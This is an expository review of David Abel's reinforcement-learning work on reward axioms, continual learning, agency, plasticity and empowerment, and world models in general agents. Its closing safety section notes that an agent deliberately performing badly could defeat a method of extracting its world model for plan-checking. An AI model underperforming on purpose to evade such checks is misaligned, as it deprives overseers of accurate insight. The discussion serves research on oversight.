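Dividing both sides by 1 + γ(t) makes each side the expected utility of a lottery. One lottery gives (t, A) with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. The other has A and B swapped. The axiom requires Alice to be indifferent between the two lotteries. If γ(t) is 1, both are fair coin tosses in which t happens half the time, and Alice must not care whether t delays A or B.

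The reward follows quickly. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. The equation becomes

u(t, A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

Applying this repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Conversely, any utility of this form satisfies the axiom, because r(t) cancels when one subtracts u(t, B) from u(t, A).

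The five axioms lead to the Markov Reward Theorem: preferences over distributions of histories satisfy all five if and only if a Markov reward with a transition-dependent discount represents them. The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. A discount of 1 on every transition gives a plain sum of rewards, a constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted sum, and a discount of 0 ends an episode.

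Abel and Ho informally restate the theorem as a result about preferences over policies, which is a slightly different claim. In a given environment, Alice only has to compare the distributions that Bob's policies can produce. Her goal can break an axiom on histories that never occur there and still have a suitable Markov reward. All five axioms are necessary only if the reward must represent every conceivable comparison correctly.

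The same-direction task violates the new axiom. "Left" and "right" are equally good as single moves, so u(left) − u(right) is 0. After a first move to the left, moving left again is fine but moving right fails the task, so u(left, left) − u(left, right) is positive. Multiplying 0 by γ(t) cannot give a positive number. Making "left" slightly better as a single move would not help, because "right" is better after a first move to the right, and γ(t) is never negative, so it cannot reverse the order. The button task, Bowling and colleagues' example, violates the axiom for the same reason.

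### Giving the reward a memory

So far, Alice's preferences have been about what Bob observes. The paper calls these subjective goals. Objective goals are about what Alice, the designer, observes, which may include more than Bob, the agent, sees. For example, Alice might notice dust that a cleaning robot's sensors miss. The theorem then applies to her histories, and she computes the reward and sends it to Bob.

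If her observations include Bob's first direction and whether he has turned, the same-direction task can satisfy the fifth axiom. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of repair, where the reward depends on history but the agent acts only on its current state. Bowling and colleagues say that the method uses a "reward bundle", a finite-state machine that defines the history-dependent reward, and that a simple construction of new states resolves the button counterexample.

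*Reward Machines* (2020), by Rodrigo Toro Icarte and others, describes a related device. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states, moves between them as events occur, and gives rewards that depend on its current state. The agent bases its actions on both the environment's state and the machine's. With three internal states, the machine can give a bonus for every third visit to the workshop. No reward machine can give a reward equal to the total number of visits so far, because that count has no upper limit.

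### Is a varying discount still one reward?

Most reinforcement learning uses a fixed discount, so the theorem supports a more permissive version of the hypothesis than the usual one. In 2019, Silviu Pitis argued that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference that seems rational, and gave axioms for a discount that depends on the state and action. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, needed only one axiom beyond the standard four. This axiom, memorylessness, requires that Alice's preference between two futures not depend on the past that led to them. Together, the five axioms yield a reward for each transition and a positive multiplier on all later utility. The multiplier can exceed 1, as in a game where picking up a token doubles all later points. Bowling and colleagues cap the multiplier at 1 but also allow it to be 0, in which case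 everything that follows is irrelevant. Apart from these limits, their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, called additivity, to get a plain sum of rewards, in which every multiplier is 1. Under an even stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, only the first and last states matter, so reward is the change in a number attached to each state. This axiom suits chess, where it doesn't matter how a player won, but not gymnastics.

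They conclude that an ordinary sum of rewards may not be enough even for memoryless preferences. Bowling and colleagues avoid this conclusion by including the discount in their definition of "cumulative sum". For objective goals, Alice multiplies the reward by the discounts before sending Bob a single number. This number is no longer a Markov reward because it depends on the discounts of earlier transitions. Alice could send the reward and the discount separately, but that would be two signals instead of one.

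### Several objectives and risk

A common objection to scalar reward is that goals have several parts. An autonomous taxi should be safe, punctual and economical, and it is not obvious how to combine these in one number. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári showed in 2020 that merging the rewards of a constrained MDP generally cannot turn it into an ordinary one. Miura's multiple rewards can also express goals that a single reward cannot, but Bowling and colleagues point out that those goals must violate at least one axiom.

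Their reply is that some of these goals are stranger than they look. They propose sequential consistency, a principle weaker than independence, which says that what counts as good behavior from now on should not depend on pasts that did not happen. The collision limit violates this principle. Before anyone knows whether Bob's battery will fail, Alice wants him to drive recklessly if it works. Once she learns that it works, she wants him to drive carefully. This is a strong reply to limits on averages, since Bob would be allowed to hit things because of a breakdown that never occurred. It does not work against strict priorities, which satisfy independence and lack only a break-even point.

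Rationality axioms do not guarantee a Markov reward either. In *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, Pitis, Bailey and Ba (2022) assume the standard axioms, consistency over time, and the principle that an agent should be indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good under each of its objectives. They conclude that such an agent must allow non-Markov rewards, and link the result to procrastination.

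Two objectives with different discounts can violate the fifth axiom, which forbids a delay from reversing the order of preference. Suppose that finishing an essay is worth 1 and loses 10% of its value with each day of delay, while watching a film is worth 1.2 and loses half. The film is worth more today (1.2 against 1), but if both are put off until tomorrow, the essay is worth more (0.9 against 0.6). An agent that recalculates every day will keep planning to write the essay tomorrow but watch a film every day instead. A history-dependent reward can prevent this by tracking how far each objective has been discounted since the start.

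Bowling and colleagues also discuss risk, with an example in which Bob first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1 himself. Suppose Alice scores a policy by its average return minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a return of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a return of 1, which scores 1. The best choice depends on a past reward that is not part of Bob's state.

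The paper attributes this to the fifth axiom and says that a richer state fixes it. A richer state lets Bob follow the right policy, but a variance penalty can also violate independence, so even a history-dependent reward cannot reproduce all of Alice's preferences.

Some forms of risk aversion fit all five axioms. If the utility of winning x in total is 1 − e^(−x), each extra dollar adds less than the one before. A first gain of g followed by further gains of x then has a utility of

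(1 − e^(−g)) + e^(−g)(1 − e^(−x)).

This is the theorem's formula, with a reward of 1 − e^(−g) and a discount of e^(−g).

Finally, psychologists have found that human choices depart from the standard axioms in many ways. Bowling and colleagues answer that expressing a goal differs from the behavior that results from pursuing it, so people can have rational goals and still act irrationally.

### "Reward is Enough"

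*Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent, while this proposal is about what an agent must be able to do to maximize one. For example, a robot rewarded only for a clean kitchen might have to see, plan and understand a person who asks it to leave the cups. The proposal could be true even if no reward can represent some goals, and it could be false even if every goal can be represented.

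On TalkRL, the host called the 2021 paper on Markov reward a perfect counterpoint to *Reward is Enough*. Abel replied that the two groups had worked around the same time with slightly different aims, and that their papers could "exist in harmony". Precup and Singh co-wrote both. The same reasoning applies to the five axioms, though Abel was not discussing them, because they limit which goals a reward can represent, not which abilities an agent can acquire.

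He mentioned Goodhart's law as a separate difficulty, because a reward can have consequences that its designer never intended. A goal can satisfy every axiom and still be hard to put into numbers. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that derives a reward and discount from Alice's preferences in roughly n log n steps for n possible transitions. But Alice must say precisely which gambles she finds equally good, which few people could do reliably.

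### Incomparable values and the third dogma

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis as the third of three assumptions that shape the field. They want researchers to abandon the other two, which concern agents and learning, but to take a more nuanced view of the reward hypothesis. They say it does not deserve to be called a dogma, because Sutton openly offered it as a hypothesis.

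They argue that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that happiness and justice may be incomparable, and that a walk on the beach and breakfast may be incommensurable, with no common unit to measure both. According to the paper, completeness rules out both possibilities.

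Completeness rules out only incomparability. A person with strict priorities can rank every pair of options without having a rate at which they would trade one value for another. A common scale also requires the other axioms, especially continuity. Reward needs all of the axioms, so the conclusion still holds for it. The paper recommends being open to other languages for goals and adds that preferences are only one of them.

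### Rewards as a language

Abel and Ho pursue this idea by borrowing the distinction linguists make between syntax (the form of an expression) and semantics (its meaning). In their account, rewards add up to values, and rewards get their meaning from the ranking of policies that those values produce. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward doesn't change the meaning because the ranking stays the same.

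The reward shaping that Abel studied at Brown also preserves the best behavior if the bonus has the right form. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also aims to beat the previous day's time. If she gains by improving but loses nothing by getting slower, her best plan is to slow down and improve repeatedly. Shaping of the right form adds a matching penalty for slower days.

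Combining goals is also different from combining behaviors. In another of their examples, a rat knows two routes to a large cheese, one by way of a small blue cheese and the other by way of a small pink one. If it averages the routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. It must instead combine the goals first and then plan.

The paper also includes a table comparing the expressivity of goal languages, with Markov reward as the baseline. It rates lexicographic goals, which have strict priorities, as more expressive than Markov reward. Temporal logic is also more expressive, because it can specify the order of events, such as visiting the dock before the workshop. Average reward gets the same rating, although Bowling and colleagues designed their framework to include it as a case with no discounting. Whether average reward is more expressive than Markov reward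 therefore depends on whether the baseline's discount is fixed or can vary.

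## What counts as an agent, and what counts as learning

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues call the first dogma the environment spotlight. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no counterpart for agents. Q-learning isn't such a model because it is one algorithm an agent might run, while the MDP describes a family of problems. Without a general model of agents, the authors say, the field struggles even to define the difference between agents that plan with a model of the world ("model-based") and agents that do not ("model-free").

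The second dogma is treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. For example, an agent that has mastered Go has nothing left to learn. Abel and his coauthors want researchers also to study learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving and may never reach a final answer. Abel said on the TalkRL podcast that the usual view isn't wrong in itself, but that it would be a missed opportunity if nobody explored others.

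### Learning that never stops

Abel, Precup and colleagues had already defined this kind of learning in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In their framework, an agent is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions after each history. The designer picks a set of simpler agents, called a basis, such as all the policies that one neural network can represent with different weights. A learning rule then selects a member of the basis after each history, as gradient descent does when it changes the weights. The basis "generates" an agent if some learning rule reproduces the agent's behavior.

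The agent stops learning if, after some possible history, it acts like one member of the basis forever. If no possible history leads to this, the agent is a continual learner. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning when all the best agents are continual learners.

The main example is an environment made up of several MDPs with the same states and actions but different rewards and transitions. At each step, the environment has a 0.1% chance of switching to another MDP, and the agent cannot see which one is active. The basis contains policies that act at random 15% of the time and otherwise take the action with the highest Q value. Each MDP has a different optimal policy, so no policy in the basis stays best for long.

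The team compared two versions of Q-learning using ten such MDPs. One kept a constant step size, while the other reduced its step size to zero and so settled on a policy. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning received more reward. They call this result unsurprising, and the experiment mainly illustrates the definition.

In the interview, Abel said that in an ordinary MDP the designer wants a single point in the space of policies, while in continual learning the designer wants a path through that space. The host asked about an agent that works out which MDP is active and then recalls the solution. Abel said this is still continual learning as long as the agent must keep working out which MDP is active, so a path that cycles through three policies counts as much as one that never repeats.

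Whether an agent learns forever depends on the basis. The robot that alternates between two rooms presses button 1 in the first and button 2 in the second. If the basis is "always press 1" and "always press 2", the robot changes base policy at every step and never settles, so it is a continual learner. If the basis contains all four policies, it has settled from the start. Abel and his coauthors prove that, except in a special case, any continual learning problem also stops being one under some other basis.

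They give two replies to the objection that this makes the definition vacuous. They conjecture that any definition of learning needs an arbitrary reference point, and they point out that in practice computing resources and network design restrict the choice. The second reply is better because an engineer can use it to choose a basis, although the definition still allows the two-button basis. If the basis depends on computing resources, more memory can also remove the need to learn. A single fixed rule could infer the active MDP from recent rewards, and a basis that included the best such rule would already contain an optimal agent.

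*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) uses the definition to show that an agent can be a continual learner under ergodicity-like assumptions, meaning roughly that long-run averages do not depend on where the agent started.

### When a bounded agent has converged

Researchers often say that an agent has converged when its behavior or performance in each state of the environment stops changing. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) wanted definitions that refer to the agent's own states instead. A bounded agent has finitely many internal states, each of which includes its weights, memory and everything else about it. It updates its state after each step and chooses actions based on that state.

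The first definition is based on the smallest number of internal states needed to reproduce everything the agent might still do. This number never rises, and the agent has converged in behavior when the number stops falling. An agent that has settled on one slot machine needs one state, and an agent that has settled on a policy in an MDP needs at most one state per observation.

The second definition compares occasions when the agent is in the same internal state. The agent's distortion is the largest gap in expected performance between two such occasions, and it too can only fall over time. The agent has converged in performance when its distortion stops falling. In an MDP, any agent that always remembers its latest observation has zero distortion throughout, even while it is learning, because the environment's state and the agent's own state together determine its expected performance.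 In other environments, the two kinds of convergence can happen at different times.

Under the first definition, every bounded agent converges in behavior, even one that keeps changing its policy forever. This is because the definition uses a whole number that never rises and never drops below one, so it must eventually stop falling. Convergence here means only that the agent's future behavior will not become any simpler to describe, so an agent can converge and still be a continual learner.

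### Agency and reference frames

Someone must choose the basis before asking whether an agent is still learning. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency as a whole requires such choices, which together form a reference frame. The paper starts from four conditions for agency, taken largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde.

An agent must first have a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, where the stick could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For a program that uses a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers, and the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

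Second, an agent must be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Kenton and colleagues developed a method for finding agents in a causal model, and noted that the agents it finds depend on which variables the model includes.

Third, an agent must have goals. But any behavior is consistent with some goal. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20° could be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. Similarly, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. The definition therefore needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.

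The last condition is adaptivity. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, so it is adaptive unless adaptivity requires a change in the policy itself.

The conclusion does not follow from these four claims alone, because a combination of frame-dependent conditions can have the same answer in every frame. For example, whether a cup is to the left or right of a lamp depends on where the viewer stands, but it is not both from any position. The argument requires a system that meets all four conditions in one frame and fails at least one in another.

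A working thermostat is such a system. Suppose the boundary encloses the device, its switch counts as the source of its action, and its goal is a room at 20°. It is then an agent if any response to temperature counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires a change in how it responds. This shows that agency depends on the frame in some cases, but not that it does for every system. Abel and his coauthors acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

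The paper calls the choices arbitrary, which invites the objection that agency becomes arbitrary too. Abel replied on TalkRL that some frames support more valid conclusions than others. He hoped researchers would find principles for choosing among them, perhaps by favoring the shortest description of a system. When the host asked whether evolution is an agent, Abel guessed that most people would say no and suggested looking for principles that agree with that answer.

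This reply is promising but incomplete. Speed also depends on a frame, but physics has exact rules for converting a speed measured on a train into one measured from the platform, and there are no such rules yet for agency. Also, if researchers choose frames to match their intuitions, they cannot use those frames to settle cases where intuitions conflict.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, look for a form of agency that does not depend on an observer to assign it. They say an agent whose reward comes from an engineer has no goals of its own. An animal's rewards might come from bodily needs, and those needs from evolution, but evolution requires things that already maintain and copy themselves.

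They therefore begin with a virus-like chemical system. Its catalysts produce one another and the material for a container, and the container holds the catalysts together. Either process alone would exhaust itself, but together they can repair the system after damage. On this account, the system has a boundary and can succeed or fail at persisting, regardless of who observes it.

If this is right, it weakens the claims about boundaries and goals, at least for living things. A defender of frame-dependence could answer that treating persistence as the goal that matters is itself a principle for choosing a frame. Hamidi and Deacon also concede that their minimal agency is not enough to explain human agency.

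They accept the criticism in *Three Dogmas* of the second dogma, which treats learning as search, but object that the paper never defines adaptation. They propose that adaptation combines two processes, one that improves fitness and one that produces novelty without any objective, as when organisms that are merely surviving spread into new niches. The 2023 definition of continual learning partly answers their complaint because it describes learning without an end, but it still ranks agents by a given measure of performance.

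### Plasticity and empowerment

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Abel, Bowling and colleagues measure two capacities that any agent seems to need. Empowerment, an idea from 2005, is how much an agent's actions can influence its later observations. Plasticity is how much its observations influence its later actions.

Both definitions build on mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about one quantity that disappear when one learns another. Mutual information, written I, is symmetric, so it cannot show which side influenced the other. Directed information solves this by adding up, step by step, what one side's past signals reveal about the other's next signal, beyond what the other's own past reveals. If the agent acts first at each step,

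plasticity = Σᵢ I(observations before step i; action i | earlier actions)

empowerment = Σᵢ I(actions up to step i; observation i | earlier observations).

These formulas apply to one agent in one environment. In the general definitions, plasticity is the maximum over a set of environments, and empowerment is the maximum over a set of agents. The team also extended directed information to any two windows of time, so researchers can measure, for example, how early observations affect much later actions.

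The mirror result holds because an agent and an environment are both rules that turn a history into a signal, so swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns the definition of one into the definition of the other. The agent's plasticity is therefore the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment is the environment's plasticity.

Suppose Alice tosses a fair coin and sends Bob the result as one bit, and Bob sends the same bit back. Bob's reply is equally likely to be 0 or 1 to someone who doesn't know Alice's message, but certain to someone who does. Bob's plasticity is therefore 1 bit, and his empowerment is 0 because the coin determined what he saw. If Alice is the agent and Bob is her environment, her empowerment is 1 bit and her plasticity is 0.

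The second main result limits the sum of the two quantities over the same pair of windows:

plasticity + empowerment ≤ the smaller of (number of actions × log₂|A|) and (number of observations × log₂|O|),

where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. The reason is a conservation law, by which the information flowing in the two directions adds up to the total that the actions and observations share. That total cannot exceed what either sequence can carry. In the example, the limit is 1 bit and Bob's plasticity uses all of it. (The printed bound subtracts the first step's number from the last, which would give a limit of 0 here, so one must count the steps instead.)

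The paper illustrates the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, chance alone controls the light, so the mouse can learn the most from watching it. At the other end, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse can learn nothing new from watching it.

The paper says that an agent's plasticity strictly determines how much empowerment it can achieve, but the bound only sets a maximum, so an agent well below it can increase both plasticity and empowerment. Abel was more careful in the interview, saying that there can be a tension between the two "in some cases".

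The plasticity measure counts bits regardless of their value. A fire alarm and a coin toss can each send one bit, and an agent that reacts to either gets the same score. When the host raised this, Abel agreed and said he was optimistic about connecting the measure to problem solving. Plasticity also does not require learning, since Bob could copy coin tosses forever without getting better at anything. In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) uses a similar measure but also reports how much the agent's parameters change, to separate learning from mere reaction.

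Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, show what happens when an agent maximizes plasticity. A Bellman equation defines the value of a situation by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. In theirs, s and a are the latest state and action, and s′ and a′ are the next ones:

V(s, a) = max E[log(π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a)) + γV(s′, a′)].

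Here π is the policy and q is its average over the possible next states. The logarithm is large when the new state makes an action much more likely than it would otherwise be. Lucas and Precup prove that the equation has a unique solution, although it does not exactly match the original definition of plasticity.

In one test, an agent that maximizes only plasticity can enter a room where every action leads to a random position or a room where it can move freely. It chooses the random room, where it has plenty to react to but can't control where it goes next, so maximizing plasticity alone is a poor goal.

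A different problem arises in deterministic environments, where an agent's past actions fix everything it will see, so its plasticity is zero. For example, a robot that uses a camera to find its way through a fixed maze has zero plasticity. The authors suggest instead measuring how much observations influence the agent's memory or beliefs.

The mirror result implies that an agent with a deterministic policy has zero empowerment. This is a problem for the authors' speculation that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero, because every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. They could instead use the maximum over all the policies the agent might have followed, but someone would have to decide which policies to include, which is again a choice of frame.

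### What a general agent must know

*Three Dogmas* expresses a hope for general laws about agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models* (also published as *General Agents Need World Models*). They show that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains an approximate model of its environment. A model here means the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

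The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent fully observes, with at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

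The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can step left and then try to get the door to open at most k times in ten pulls, or step right and try to get it to open more than k times. If the true probability is 0.7, the first option succeeds 35% of the time when k is 6 and 62% of the time when k is 7. A good agent therefore steps right for 6 and left for 7, which reveals a probability near 0.7.

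A less competent agent may choose wrongly when the options are close, but more pulls give a better estimate. For a transition with probability P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5, n = 51 and an optimal agent, the limit is 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as an optimal one, the limit rises to about 0.14. Rare events are harder to recover, since with P = 0.01 and an optimal agent the limit is about 0.02, twice the probability itself.

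The result does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices provide no information about those probabilities.

The team also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

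The authors conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is true of what an agent must learn, but not of how to train it, because a model-free method can produce a policy that implicitly contains the model. The authors acknowledge that the theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem.

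*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to train language models to simulate agents' environments. The theorem supports this only indirectly, since it doesn't establish whether a separate simulator helps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses settings that the original theorem left out.

### Statements on AI safety

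Abel has said little publicly about AI risk or governance, apart from a 2024 talk at a workshop on safety in reinforcement learning and a co-authored 2025 paper on "black swans", rare events with severe consequences. His joint papers on agency mention safety briefly. The plasticity paper suggests that balancing plasticity and empowerment could matter for designing safe agents, because an agent needs enough plasticity to adapt and enough empowerment to influence its environment.

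Several safety proposals need an accurate world model to check an agent's plans, and a common worry is that agents will become capable before people can build one. In the world-models paper, Richens and colleagues respond that people could extract the model from the agent itself, and that this model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks.

So far, they have demonstrated this only in very small environments. The guarantee also assumes that the agent is competent at the goals used to question it, so an agent that deliberately performed badly could defeat the method. The method works only if the questioner already knows which goal the agent is pursuing, so even a perfect model of the environment would not reveal what the agent wants.
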